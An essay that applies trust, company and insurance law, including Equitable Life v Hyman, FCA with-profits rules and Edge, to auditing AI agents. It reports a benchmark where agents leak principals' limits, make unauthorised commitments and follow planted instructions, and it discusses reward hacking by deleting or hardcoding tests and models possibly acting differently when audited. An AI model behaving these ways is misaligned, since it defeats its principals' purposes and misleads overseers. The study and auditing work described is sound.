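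Liu wrote 252 situations and combined each with seven negotiating tactics to make 1,764 scenarios. The tests used 1,435 of them on 17 open-weight models. A program with fixed rules plays the other side. It concedes more if the agent produces good evidence or escalates the complaint, but if the agent reveals its limit, the program offers exactly that amount and does not move from it. In 30% of the situations the principal tightens the limit on the third turn, and in 10% of the scenarios the right outcome is no deal.

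Liu turned five duties from American agency law into events that a program can find in the log. The main score, "faithful success", requires the right outcome and no breach of three of those duties.

| Duty | What counts as a breach | Share of episodes, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Agreeing to terms worse than the principal's current limit | 1–26% |
| Obedience | Accepting an offer or sharing a document without the required approval | 2–23% |
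| Confidentiality | Revealing the principal's limit | 2–80% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing a sensitive fact, such as a diagnosis | 3–33% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing a weakness, such as a deadline | 0–13% |

The benchmark records candour and diligence separately. For example, it checks whether the agent misstated an offer when asking for approval, and whether the agent gave up when a company stonewalled.

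Faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple rule-based agent reached 92%, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios worked. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. In one episode, an agent asked an internet provider for a $165 credit and added that its client would complain to the regulator unless the two sides agreed on at least $145. It got $145. A reviewer who looked only at that figure would have found it within the agent's authority and missed that the agent had revealed its whole negotiating position.

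These numbers are probably a poor guide to the best current agents, because Liu tested no frontier commercial models and switched off extended reasoning where possible. The fixed opponent also exploits a revealed limit more aggressively than today's AI negotiators usually do. The method is more useful than the rankings, because an auditor can use a log to check whether an agent stayed within its authority, provided someone has written down what the agent may do. Part of this check can run before the agent commits to anything. Liu tried this on only one model, where a program that blocked unauthorised commitments stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not prevent disclosures, because it did not read the messages.

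Living principals can also change an agent's authority, which the Wang brothers could not do simply by changing their minds. In Liu's tests, 13% of the agreements that models reached after the principal tightened the limit met the old limit but not the new one. An auditor should judge an agent by the instructions in force when it acted, and ignore any preferences the user formed after seeing the result.

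The benchmark is much weaker on improper purpose. Its loyalty check tests whether the deal was worse than the principal's limit, which is a test for excess of power. An agent that overpaid a favoured seller by $25 but stayed within budget would pass. Liu also reports how good each deal was compared with the best one available, and the overpayment would lower that figure. But poor bargaining would lower it too, so an auditor could not tell from the figure which had happened.

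### Is reward hacking an improper purpose?

Reward hacking is the AI failure that most resembles fraud on a power. A system meets the wording of its goal, or scores well on the measure of it, but defeats its purpose. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a payroll program so that all its tests pass, and gives it access to every file. The agent deletes the failing tests, or writes code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The tests now pass, but staff still get the wrong pay.

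If the company had told the agent to leave the tests alone, deleting them would clearly exceed its authority. If it had not, *Grand View* is a good comparison. A company would ordinarily give an agent access to every file because the fault could be anywhere and some of the tests might be out of date. Those reasons do not justify deleting tests because they had found a fault.

The comparison is weaker on the question of purpose. The Wang trustee used its power for a purpose that the deed did not give it, whereas the coding agent did what the company literally asked. Riedl and Desai list reward hacking among the results of incomplete objectives, alongside other harms that nobody thought to rule out. On that view, much of the fault may lie with the person who wrote the goal or the developer who trained the agent. Just as a court can set aside a trustee's act without finding anyone wicked, an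 auditor can reject the agent's work before deciding who is responsible for it.

Most instructions to agents are far shorter than a trust deed, so an auditor needs a way to infer their purpose. Lord Sumption's method in *Eclairs* is a good start. When the document doesn't state the purpose, he infers it from the problem the power was meant to deal with, the power's terms and their effect, and the business context. For an agent, the evidence would include the request, the operator's standing instructions, earlier messages and the kind of access the user granted. A user who gives an agent access to their whole mailbox to book a trip presumably wants it to find a passport number and a loyalty card, not to cancel their newsletters.

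Sometimes this will not settle the purpose. "Tidy up my files" could mean making them easier to find or freeing space, and an agent that archives old photographs has served one of two sensible purposes. An auditor should then ask what the agent could reasonably have understood, and should hesitate to find an abuse. Permanently deleting the photographs would be different, because neither purpose was urgent and the agent could have asked first.

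Lord Sales suggests that finding a power's purpose is simply interpretation. Speaking mainly about contracts, he argued that a discretionary power contains its own limits, so judges may not need a separate equitable rule to supply them. Lord Sumption had insisted that the equitable rule does not depend on interpreting the document. Lord Sales later sat in *Grand View* and agreed with a judgment that kept the question of whether a decision was within the power separate from whether it was made for a proper purpose, but used ordinary rules of interpretation to find that purpose. His approach suits AI agents, because an auditor can read limits into an instruction without supposing that software has a conscience.

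### Does the auditor need to know the agent's motive?

Even if the purpose of an instruction is clear, the auditor must still work out why the agent acted. Although Lord Sumption called the test for abuse of power "necessarily subjective", judges often infer a motive from the circumstances. In *Howard Smith v Ampol* (1974), directors said they had issued new shares only because the company needed money. The company did need money, but after a 28-day trial the judge rejected their evidence because the need was not yet critical and the company normally borrowed. He found that their main aim was to reduce the holdings of two shareholders who opposed a takeover.

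When directors act for both proper and improper purposes, Lord Sumption would ask whether they would have made the same decision without the improper one. If so, he thought the decision should normally stand. This is not settled law, because only one of the other four judges in *Eclairs* fully endorsed the passage and the other three left the point open. It is still a very good question for an auditor, who can use a re-run test to repeat an agent's decision with one input changed and see whether the decision changes, which a court cannot do with a board of directors.

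An auditor could rerun the earlier $450 purchase, from a seller that had a deal with the agent's company, fifty times with the information about the deal removed. If the agent then nearly always takes the $425 offer, the deal explains the original choice, and the auditor doesn't have to settle whether the agent "wanted" to favour the seller. Liu's benchmark works similarly, because four of its seven tactics change only what the other side writes. Planting an instruction in the other side's messages raised the share of episodes with a breach by 16 percentage points compared with a cooperative opponent.

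A re-run can miss a preference that the agent acquired in training, because there is no input to remove. The auditor would then have to compare many purchases from sellers with and without a deal. Why the agent cheated hardly matters for the payroll program, because tests that the agent has never seen will show that the program still calculates the wrong pay.

Hostile or suspicious words do not prove why a person acted, and the same applies to an agent's written reasoning. *Ashley Dawson-Damer v Grampian Trust Company Ltd and another* (Burrows and Rose, 2025) describes a trustee that moved about 98% of a family fund, some $402 million, into new trusts that excluded one widow. Some of the family's advisers had written about her in terms that the trial judge called "unfair, unprofessional and unfortunate". He still rejected her claim that the real purpose was to exclude her, finding that the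 trustee had acted for tax reasons and to provide for the younger families in another branch.

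## Why did "absolute discretion" not protect Equitable Life?

The directors of Equitable Life, the world's oldest mutual insurer, also believed they were acting fairly. Article 65 of the company's constitution gave them broad power to decide how to share bonuses among policyholders. *Equitable Life Assurance Society v Hyman*, a short summary of the Court of Appeal's ruling against them, describes this power as an "absolute discretion". On 20 July 2000 the House of Lords held unanimously that the directors had exceeded it, although the article's wording did not rule out what they had done. No judge had to find bad faith or a hidden motive. The insurer closed to new business within five months of the ruling.

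### What the customers had bought

Equitable sold with-profits policies, which are life or pension policies whose payout includes bonuses set at the insurer's discretion. Customers pay premiums into a common fund, which the insurer invests, and it adds two kinds of bonus to their policies. It usually adds a declared bonus each year and cannot take it back. It settles the final bonus only when the policy pays out, and can reduce or drop it until then. Equitable broadly used declared bonuses to pass on what safe fixed-interest investments would have earned, and final bonuses to pass on the extra return from shares and property.

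To decide each customer's total payout, the directors looked at the policy's asset share, the part of the fund built up from its premiums and investment returns, minus costs. Hemsworth, in *United Kingdom insurance decisions 2000*, calls this share "notional", since no customer had a separate pot of money. As a mutual, Equitable belonged to its with-profits policyholders, so extra money for some of them had to come from the others.

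Between the 1950s and 1988, Equitable also included a guaranteed annuity rate in many of its pension policies. At retirement, a customer normally used the pension fund to buy an annuity, an income for life. The annuity rate sets how much income the fund buys, so £100,000 at 10% buys £10,000 a year. Customers with these policies could choose the guaranteed rate instead of the market rate, and Equitable charged no extra premium for the guarantee. For decades market rates were higher and hardly anyone needed it, but late in 1993 interest rates fell and market rates dropped below the guaranteed ones. Market rates recovered for a while, then fell below the guaranteed rates again and stayed there from 1995.

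### How a bonus could cancel a guarantee

Equitable responded by cutting the final bonus of anyone who used the guaranteed rate. Its actuary, Chris Headdon, explained the arithmetic to the non-executive directors in a September 1998 memorandum. The Equitable Life Inquiry's *Annuity Guarantees and the Hyman Case*, part of Lord Penrose's official report on the company, reproduces the memorandum. Headdon imagined a customer with a guaranteed fund of £80,000 and a final bonus of £20,000, making £100,000 in total, whose policy guaranteed a rate of 10%.

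If the market rate was 9%, the whole fund would buy £9,000 a year in the market. The customer might reasonably have expected the guarantee to produce £10,000. Equitable instead cut the final bonus to £10,000, which left a fund of £90,000, and 10% of that is £9,000. For any market rate below 10%, the reduced bonus in pounds was:

$$\text{final bonus}=\max\left(0,\ 100{,}000\times\frac{\text{market rate}}{10\%}-80{,}000\right)$$

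| Market rate | Income from the whole fund at the market rate | Final bonus if the customer used the guarantee | Income using the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10,000 | £20,000 | £10,000 |
| 9% | £9,000 | £10,000 | £9,000 |
| 8% | £8,000 | nil | £8,000 |
| 7.5% | £7,500 | nil | £8,000 |

The guarantee therefore added nothing to this customer's income until the market rate fell below 8%, and by then the final bonus had gone. Equitable could truthfully say that it always paid the guaranteed rate on the guaranteed £80,000 and had never promised anyone a final bonus.

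### What the insurer knew in 1993

The Equitable Life Inquiry found that managers had conceived this plan by early 1983, but found no evidence that they showed it to the board before December 1993. Even then, it appeared only in one new paragraph of the notes attached to a paper on bonus rates, not in the paper's main text.

A few weeks earlier, on 29 November 1993, Headdon had warned Roy Ranson, the chief executive, that customers might think the company "a bit underhand" if it changed the bonus without updating its literature. In the same memorandum, he weighed being open against drawing attention to the guarantees. In a note that reached Headdon in January 1994, Andrew Soundy, a more junior actuary, said he thought the company was "effectively reneging on its guarantees" and might one day have to change course and compensate people who had already retired. He suggested spreading the cost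 among everyone who held a guarantee. His seniors did not take up the idea, and customers got no direct explanation of the adjustment until 1996.

Staff's statements to customers made this worse. Until 1988 the company's illustrations applied the guaranteed rate to the whole fund, including the final bonus. In January 1985 an employee wrote to one policyholder that if interest rates were low at retirement, the guaranteed rates would apply "to ensure that you enjoy an attractive level of benefit". The employee apparently did not know that the final bonus might shrink if interest rates were low.

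### Four judges, four readings of one power

By 1998 policyholders were complaining to an ombudsman and newspapers were covering the story. Equitable's solicitors confirmed that the directors had a wide discretion, but pointed out that nothing in the policies would lead a customer to expect this use of it. A barrister compared the directors to trustees and advised that courts do not interfere with trustees' decisions unless they act in bad faith, which is close to what Lord Cairns said in *Gisborne*.

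Equitable decided to sue first so that it could frame the question. It chose Alan Hyman as the defendant, a customer who had already moved his pension elsewhere and complained to the ombudsman. The company had earlier considered choosing "tame" defendants, but Hyman was not one. His barrister was Jonathan Sumption, who later, as Lord Sumption, gave the leading judgment in *Eclairs*.

Equitable won completely in the High Court. The judge found the discretion wide enough to cover the directors' decision and saw nothing irrational in how they had used it. He found that they had considered every relevant factor and no irrelevant ones. A reviewer who looked only at the quality of the directors' deliberation would therefore have found no fault.

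The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in January 2000 by two votes to one. The three judges disagreed about what kind of question they had to decide.

*"Legitimate Expectations" in Company Law and Public Law*, a commentary on the ruling, labels Lord Woolf's approach as public law, Lord Justice Waller's as contract, and that of Lord Justice Morritt, who sided with Equitable, as company law.

Lord Woolf accepted that the reduced bonuses did not directly contradict any term of the policies. According to the law firm CMS, he thought the directors had misused their discretion, because its purpose was not to make particular contractual rights more or less attractive. CMS Law-Now's *Court of Appeal rules against equitable life* (2000) adds that he compared the court's role to judicial review, in which judges can require a public body to take its decision again. Lord Justice Waller thought the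 policies themselves forbade a bonus that depended on which annuity the customer chose. But he saw no reason why Equitable could not pay a lower bonus to everyone who held a guarantee, whether they used it or not, which would let the company keep most of the money where it was despite losing the case.

### The limit that nobody had written down

In the House of Lords, Lord Steyn began with the wording of article 65. He agreed with Equitable that nothing in it expressly stopped the directors from overriding the guarantees, and he did not think a generous interpretation could supply such a restriction.

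Lord Steyn then asked whether the article contained an implied term, which is an unwritten term that a court treats as part of the parties' bargain. The test is strict, because the term must be necessary and cannot contradict the express words. He thought this one passed. Final bonuses were "not bounty", since customers' premiums helped to pay for them, and the directors held their discretion for the customers' benefit. The obvious commercial purpose of a guaranteed rate was to leave customers better off than they would be at market rates if those rates fell. The policy also let the customer, not the company, choose the rate. People who made such a bargain must have assumed that the directors would not use their discretion in a way that conflicted with it.

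During the hearing, Lord Hoffmann tested the same point with an imaginary "balloon" policy, under which any final bonus would count double. He plainly thought the directors could not give its holders half the usual bonus, because that would make the doubling worthless.

Lord Steyn said that, on his approach, the question of improper purpose did not arise. In 2001 Equitable asked two barristers, Warren and Lowe, to look for ways of softening the decision. They concluded in *Joint Opinion* that the ruling depended on a bonus policy's effect, so a sincere wish to be fair could not justify a policy that eroded the guarantee. They found no realistic prospect of reopening the decision.

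Lord Cooke put more weight on purpose. He thought a court could strike down the misuse of a discretion, however broad, and cited *Howard Smith v Ampol*, where directors issued shares to defeat two shareholders. He could not see how paying customers a smaller bonus for using the guarantee was consistent with the purpose of a policy that included it. He thought a reasonable customer would not expect such a reduction unless the policy clearly said so. The other three judges agreed with both speeches, so the case does not draw a sharp line between an implied limit and a proper purpose.

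Warren and Lowe doubted parts of the reasoning. Lord Steyn relied on the guarantee being a good selling point, but they objected that it was a strong selling point only if it already meant what he said it meant. The objection is logically fair, but it loses some force because the illustrations Equitable gave customers until 1988 presented the guarantee as having that meaning. They also pointed out that no implied term would have prevented the company from reducing the bonus if the policies had explicitly said it could.

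### The case for equal treatment, and who paid

Equitable's fairness argument was stronger than its defeat suggests. Two customers might have paid the same premiums over the same years and each built up £100,000, but only one was guaranteed an income of £10,000 a year, at no extra cost. At a market rate of 9%, that income would cost about £111,000 to provide, so other members would have to cover the extra £11,000.

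Alan Nash, then the chief executive, added that the customers who objected to the directors' flexibility over final bonuses had already gained from it. Because the directors believed they could adjust those bonuses, they had put more of the fund into shares and property, and all members had received higher bonuses as a result, including those with guarantees. If the directors had known that they must pay the guaranteed rate on the full fund, he argued, they would have invested more cautiously.

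The Equitable Life Inquiry answered critics of the ruling by asking whether they would have bought a pension from a company that told them it might later sell different policies to other people, and then override the earlier buyers' terms to be fair to the newcomers. Equitable had also created much of the conflict by keeping the new policies in the same fund when it stopped selling guarantees in 1988, partly so that it could advertise an unbroken investment record. It did not always treat the fund as one pool, since German policyholders received returns that reflected German assets. The fairness argument was a good reason to separate the two groups in 1988, but a much weaker reason to take back something that one group had already bought.

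Lord Justice Waller suggested keeping the cost among the customers with guarantees, which the lawyers called ring-fencing. Lord Steyn rejected this because it would erode the guarantees in another way. His reasoning would probably have ruled out Soundy's 1994 proposal too.

A simplified example from Warren and Lowe compares two ways of dividing the money. Two customers pay £1,000 each, and their combined fund grows to £5,000. One has a guaranteed rate of 12.5%, the other has no guarantee, and the market rate is 10%. Equitable's method gives each of them benefits worth £2,500. If both must receive the same nominal bonus, that bonus is £1,222 each, and the customer with the guarantee gets a higher income.

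| Method | Income with a guarantee | Income without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Equitable's reduced bonus | £250 a year | £250 a year |
| The same bonus for both | £278 a year | £222 a year |

The ruling moved money from customers without guarantees to customers with them. CMS's *House of Lords delivers Equitable Life judgement* likewise predicted lower bonuses for members whose policies had no guarantee. A summary sentence early in the inquiry's report describes the transfer the other way round, which must be a mistake.

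Headdon had estimated the worst-case cost at about £1.5 billion in 1998. In response to the ruling, the board put the company up for sale and removed bonuses for the first seven months of 2000. No buyer came forward, and in December Equitable closed to new business. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Final Decision* (2005) describes the further bonus cuts that followed and the bigger deductions for people who took their money out. The guarantees forced the board to put the company up for sale, though the company also had other problems.

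Many customers without guarantees then complained that nobody had warned them. The ombudsman's lead case concerned Ms E, who bought a pension on an Equitable adviser's recommendation. The company's lawyers had already told it that a court might reject its bonus policy, and the ombudsman held that the adviser should have told her about the risk. More than a thousand similar complaints were waiting. Any compensation would come out of the remaining members' fund, and many of them had lost money too.

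### When an AI agent has to "use its judgement"

An instruction to an AI agent can be as open as article 65, and the people it affects may have been promised things that the instruction does not mention. Suppose an electricity co-operative with 1,000 members asks an agent to share a yearly surplus of £170,000 among them, using its judgement and treating everyone fairly. Two hundred members joined on terms that cap their prices, and this year the cap has saved each of them £150. The agent pays those members £50 each and everyone else £200. It has followed its instruction and has a respectable reason, but the capped members are now no better off than if they had never had a cap.

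An auditor who read only the instruction would probably approve the payments, so the auditor also needs the membership terms, the advertising and anything the agent told members earlier. The auditor can then re-run the decision with the cap deleted from one member's record. If that raises the member's payment by exactly £150, the agent is using its discretion to cancel the promise. Like Lord Steyn, the auditor can establish this from the effect, without deciding what the agent was trying to do. This conclusion would change if the terms had clearly stated that savings from the cap would count against a member's share of the surplus. If the co-operative never gave the agent the terms, the co-operative is mostly to blame, but the payments still need correcting.

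The correction would also take money from most members. Equal payments from the same surplus would be £170 each, so 200 members would gain £120 each and the other 800 would lose £30 each. An auditor should work out those figures before recommending a remedy, and should make sure someone represents the 800. Equitable's lawyers advised that customers without guarantees did not need their own representative in court, because the company could put their case. In the co-operative, the 800 have no reason to complain about the first set of payments, so an auditor who starts from complaints may not hear from them until their own payments fall.

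## How do insurance rules keep bonus decisions fair without fixing them?

The House of Lords stopped Equitable Life from using bonuses to cancel a guarantee, but did not say how large a bonus should be. An insurer still has to divide one fund among customers who joined in different years, paid in different amounts and were promised different things. British insurers do this under rules made by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. The rules for with-profits policies are in chapter 20 of its Conduct of Business Sourcebook (COBS 20).

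An insurer's central duty under the FCA's *COBS 20.2 Treating with-profits policyholders fairly* is to have "good reason to believe" that its payouts on individual policies are fair. The FCA gives insurers a figure to compare their payouts with, limits how far payouts may differ from it, and makes insurers explain their methods in advance, but it does not set the payouts itself.

The current text of COBS 20.2 dates from 26 June 2026, when the FCA's *Targeted Clarifications of Handbook Materials Instrument 2026* came into force. Every paragraph that changed that day mentions the Consumer Duty, a general obligation on firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The rules on the size of payouts date from 2007 and 2016. According to the FCA, the Consumer Duty does not create a fiduciary relationship where none existed, so it does not make an insurer its customers' trustee.

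### Comparing each payout with asset share

The comparison uses the policy's asset share, which Equitable's directors also used. Insurers usually smooth their payouts by holding back some gains from good years to top up payouts in bad ones. The FCA has them use the asset share before smoothing. An insurer may calculate the asset share for each policy or estimate it from a few specimen policies that represent a group.

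Unless the comparison would be unreasonable, the insurer must then do the following for maturity payments, which it makes when policies reach the end of their term.

- Set a target range for all its policies or for each group of them. The range is a percentage of asset share and must include 100%.
- Run the fund with the aim of bringing every maturity payment within the range.
- Pay outside the range only if it has good reason to believe that at least 90% of the group's maturity payments have fallen, or will fall, inside it.
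- Aim, over the longer term, to pay out 100% of asset share in total.

Say 1,000 policies mature this year, each with an asset share of £40,000, and the insurer has chosen a range of 80% to 120% of that share, or £32,000 to £48,000.

| Customers | Payout each | Percentage of asset share | In the range? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | £42,000 | 105% | Yes | £21 million |
| 400 | £40,000 | 100% | Yes | £16 million |
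| 100 | £30,000 | 75% | No | £3 million |
| 1,000 | | 100% overall | 90% of payouts | £40 million |

The insurer has paid out exactly 100% of asset share, and exactly 90% of the payouts are in the range. If it had paid one more customer £30,000, only 89.9% of the payouts would be in the range, which is too low.

The hundred customers in the third row are each £10,000 short, and the insurer cannot justify that by the totals alone. It must aim to pay within the range on every policy. The 10% allows for misses, not for a plan to underpay a tenth of its customers. The insurer also needs good reason to believe that £30,000 was fair to those hundred customers, and it would struggle to find such a reason if they had all bought their policies from the same branch.

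A payout can also be above the range for a good reason. A customer with a guaranteed minimum of £50,000 must get £50,000, even if that is 125% of asset share, because the FCA's fairness rules do not release an insurer from its contracts. Total payouts also don't have to equal 100% of total asset share every year. An insurer might pay 107% on average after a crash and 95% after a boom.

The insurer also chooses the width of the range. A range of 50% to 150% would include 100% too, and hardly any payouts would fall outside it. An insurer might find such a range hard to defend as fair, but the 90% rule would allow it.

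An insurer today may deduct the cost of guarantees from asset share only under a plan that its board has approved and its published statement of practices describes, so it cannot recover that cost quietly the way Equitable did. The deductions must be proportionate to the cost. The insurer can change the planned deductions only if conditions have changed or customers have used policy options that alter what the fund owes.

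### A published method and a committee that can object

The published statement is called the Principles and Practices of Financial Management. Under the FCA's *COBS 20.3 Principles and Practices of Financial Management*, the principles are lasting standards and the practices are current methods. The practices must be detailed enough for a knowledgeable observer to understand the main risks and rewards of holding a policy. They cover how the insurer calculates and smooths payouts, sets bonus rates, invests, and shares out expenses.

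The statement resembles the documents in which AI developers describe how their models should behave, but insurers have less freedom to rewrite theirs. Apart from corrections and minor edits, an insurer may change the statement only to respond to new conditions, to protect policyholders, or to help its practices better achieve its principles. The insurer must keep each version for five years.

The FCA's *COBS 20.5 With-profits governance* also requires each fund to have a with-profits committee of at least three members with suitable skills, although a small or simple fund may use an independent person or non-executive directors instead. The committee advises the board on whether the insurer is following its published statement and how the insurer handles conflicts between groups. It must consider the relative interests of customers with and without valuable guarantees, the conflict at the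 centre of the Equitable case. It does not set bonuses or deal with individual complaints.

The board can overrule the committee, but must give its reasons in full, allow time for a reply and consider it. If the committee thinks the disagreement is serious enough, it can ask the insurer to notify the regulator, though the FCA expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances. One weakness is that the board decides whether the committee's members are independent. It should give reasons if it accepts someone who has, for example, worked for the company in the past five years or has close family ties to a director.

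The FCA also expects an insurer to be able to show that it took reasonable care to be fair, and this includes having evidence that it followed its own procedures. An insurer can therefore be criticised even for a fair payout if nobody can show how it arrived at the figure.

### What the FCA found when it checked

For its *Review of the fair treatment of with-profits customers* (2019), the FCA examined eight insurers that held about 80% of with-profits assets. Customers had about £274 billion in these funds at the end of 2017. The FCA read the firms' documents, questioned the firms and worked through some of their decisions as case studies. It concluded that most were taking reasonable care. It also found poor practices, but in most cases no evidence that they had harmed customers.

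All eight insurers had the required governance on paper, but for some decisions the FCA found little evidence that anyone had effectively challenged management's proposals. Some minutes recorded little beyond the outcome. At one insurer, a review indicated that the charges to a sub-fund had been significantly higher than the cost of running it, yet the actuary advising on the fund recommended no change and nobody in the governance process objected. Committees could change decisions by objecting, and one persuaded its firm to offer the with-profits fund a discount on annuity prices.

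Several insurers had not been doing the required yearly check for excess surplus, the money a fund holds beyond what it needs. One argued that it intended to pay everything out over the fund's lifetime, but a customer who leaves early could still miss out. Some had gone up to ten years without updating their plans for winding down closed funds.

Another firm set its target for safety reserves across the whole company. One of its funds held less than the target percentage and others held more, and the FCA warned that these differences might go unchallenged. For four years, nobody at the firm actively reviewed how much one fund was distributing while its surplus grew. The FCA saw a high risk that customers who left during those years had not received a fair share.

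The review is good evidence of how insurers make decisions, but weaker evidence of what they pay out. It gives no figures for how many payouts fell within their target ranges, so it cannot show how much protection the 90% rule provides.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of customer outcomes delivered by smaller mutual life insurers* (January 2026) covered 13 mutuals with assets under £1 billion. Some understood well what their with-profits customers were getting, but in general the firms did not clearly explain how their business strategy complied with COBS 20.2. Some firms sold policies without bonuses through the with-profits fund but did not explain why this was fair to the with-profits customers, who would absorb any losses.

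Mutual insurers have told the FCA that they find parts of COBS 20 hard to apply, and the regulator planned to discuss this with the industry during 2026. In 2019 it suspected that some of the outdated plans and sparse minutes were due to a lack of resources. A system of committees, actuaries and records is expensive, and a mutual has no outside shareholders to help pay for it.

### When nobody has a measurable share

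Asset share works because an insurer can trace roughly what each customer's premiums have earned. The trustees in *Edge & Ors v Pension Ombudsman & Anor* (Court of Appeal, 1999) had no comparable measure. They ran a pension scheme for the staff of industrial training boards, and its rules fixed each member's pension, so nobody owned a proportion of the fund.

In 1993 the scheme's actuary reported a surplus of £29.9 million. The scheme risked losing part of its tax exemption if it kept too much of the surplus, so the trustees divided it as follows.

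| Use of the surplus | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lower contributions from employers | £10.9 million |
| Extra pension for members still in service on 1 April 1994 | £6.6 million |
| Lower contributions from employees | £2.9 million |
| Reserve | £9.5 million |

Pensioners received only their usual cost-of-living increases. Eric Nicholson, who had more than 25 years' service, was due to be made redundant on 31 December 1993 and missed the extra pension by three months. He complained that new employees who had barely contributed to the surplus would share in it at the expense of people who had helped build it.

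The Pensions Ombudsman decided that the trustees had broken a duty to be impartial. The High Court and the Court of Appeal both disagreed, because the ombudsman had asked whether he thought the decision was fair. The trustees had to consider improving benefits, but could have decided not to. They could also favour people still at work. The scheme needed employers who could afford to contribute and employees who wanted to join, and the trustees had taken into account that pensions in payment were already linked to inflation. The Court of Appeal said that the duty to be impartial is only the ordinary duty to use a power for its purpose, consider what is relevant and ignore what is not, and that the trustees decide how much weight to give each factor.

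Nicholson's share of the extra pension was zero, which would be outside any sensible target range. A reviewer using such a range would have flagged the decision, but the court upheld it. The flag would still have given the reviewer a reason to ask the trustees why they had chosen that date. They chose it mainly to concentrate the money on people with the most service ahead of them and to spare employers extra redundancy costs.

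The court did allow for something like an asset share. If a surplus had plainly come from members' past contributions, those members would have a strong claim to better benefits, though the trustees would not have to grant them. In *Edge*, Nicholson's side had to show that the trustees had gone wrong, whereas under COBS 20 an insurer should be able to show the FCA that it took care.

### Tolerance bands for an AI agent's decisions

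An auditor could use a band wherever an AI agent makes many similar decisions. Suppose an airline's agent decides goodwill payments for 1,000 late-luggage claims a month. The auditor could work out a reference payment for each claim, accept anything from 80% to 120% of it, and read only the files outside that band. The auditor could also track the monthly total to see whether payments were drifting up or down. Deciding every claim again would take too long and would replace the agent's discretion with the auditor's.

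Since there is no asset share for a lost suitcase, the reference value has to come from somewhere else.

- **Past decisions.** The airline knows what its staff paid for similar claims. These figures are easy to get, but they include any unfairness in the old decisions.
- **A human panel.** Experienced staff decide a few dozen specimen claims without seeing the agent's answers, and the auditor takes the middle figure for each.
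- **A rough formula.** The airline might adopt a sum for each day of delay plus the cost of essentials. It will not fit every case, but it only has to be good enough for a comparison.
- **The agent's usual answer.** The auditor runs each claim many times and takes the most common result.

The first three depend on a view of what is fair. A fixed sum per day treats every passenger alike, while a payment based on loss gives more to someone who missed a paid job. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), which compares the fairness criteria in language models' stated reasoning with human judgements, recommends auditing a model's criterion and showing it to users. The airline should probably choose the criterion itself and publish it before the audit, as an insurer publishes its practices. Otherwise the auditor will apply their own idea of fairness, which was the ombudsman's mistake in *Edge*.

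The agent's usual answer is the easiest reference value to obtain but the weakest, because comparing a decision with it tests only consistency. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour every time, the agents scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order, but only 0.69 for the details they entered, such as dates and search terms. The score for details was 0.52 for deliberately vague requests and 0.72 for clearer ones, so the agents varied more when their instructions left them more discretion.

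All six models are now old, but other work from 2026 also found variation. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs of four models, and all four behaved inconsistently on identical inputs. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations about responsibility in healthcare, ten times for each situation. The median model gave its most common answer between 63% and 84% of the time, depending on the question.

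Yagubyan found that differences in detail did not predict whether an agent completed its task correctly, so an auditor should not treat every difference as a fault. But in a luggage claim, the amount of money is one of those details. Running the same claim through the agent fifty times would show how much of a passenger's payment depends on chance. If the results often fell outside the band, the airline would have a problem even if its monthly total looked right. A consistent agent could still be unfair, for example by underpaying everyone from one country by the same amount.

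### How a band can hide unfairness to a small group

Suppose the reference payment is £100 for each of the 1,000 claims. The agent pays £102 to 900 passengers and £82 to the 100 who wrote in Portuguese. Every payment is within the band and the total is exactly £100,000. By these measures the airline has done better than the insurer in the earlier example, yet each passenger who wrote in Portuguese has received £20 less than everyone else.

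Real gaps may be smaller. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests differed only in names that suggested race or gender, nearly all the models split the money equally. When the people's stories also differed, making the comparison less obvious, the average gap between white claimants and other groups grew from $36 to $121. If four people share $10,000, $121 is about 5% of an equal share, which a band of 20% either side could easily miss.

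The models made much larger distinctions between causes of need. On average, they gave $469 more to people whose need had an outside cause, such as being laid off, than to people whose need came from a voluntary choice, such as quitting. People whose need had a stigmatised cause, such as drinking, got a further $691 less. A band around an equal share would catch many of these differences but could miss the racial gap, even though a charity might well regard the differences by cause as legitimate and the racial gap as intolerable.

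The auditor should therefore compare group averages as well as individual payments. If payments to similar people have a standard deviation of *s*, and a group contains *n* people, chance alone will usually move the group's average by no more than about

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a standard deviation of 10%, two standard errors are 2% for a group of a hundred, so the Portuguese writers' 18% shortfall would be obvious. For a group of four, two standard errors are 10%, and the auditor could not distinguish a 5% gap from chance.

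Re-run tests can help with very small groups, because running one claim a few hundred times in each language, or under each name, produces far more decisions than the real group could supply. The versions should not be shown to the model side by side. Lukk suggests that models may have split the money equally because they detected an audit. They may also have been reacting to prompts that resembled bias tests in their training, or treating equal claims equally.

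The test should also ask for decisions in the same form as the agent's real ones. Lukk's models slightly favoured ethnic minorities when they rated claimants one at a time, but put some of the same groups slightly lower when they ranked claimants against each other. An auditor who asked the luggage agent to rank passengers could easily get the direction of a bias wrong.

Someone still has to decide which groups to compare. Insurers define their own groups when they set target ranges, and an auditor who relies on a standard list will probably start with race, gender and age. In *Edge*, the excluded members included people leaving work shortly before 1 April 1994, a group that a standard list would not include. To find a group like that, the auditor could sort the payments by size and look for what the people paid least have in common.

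## Did the decision-maker consider the right things?

Trustees can make a payment that is within their power, serves the power's proper purpose and compares well with the other beneficiaries' payments, but still have hardly thought about it. Ruth's youngest grandchild has no right to any particular sum from the family trust, but does have a right to the trustees' proper consideration, and a court can ask whether they gave it.

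### Trustees who never decided

In *Turner v Turner* (1984), a farmer had set up a discretionary trust that he did not understand, with family friends as the trustees. For years they "merely signed when requested", as the judge found. Lord Walker recounts that they thought reading the documents would intrude on the farmer's affairs, and that they did not know they had any discretion while he was alive. The judge held that three deeds distributing trust property were void, because trustees who have never applied their minds to a power have not used it.

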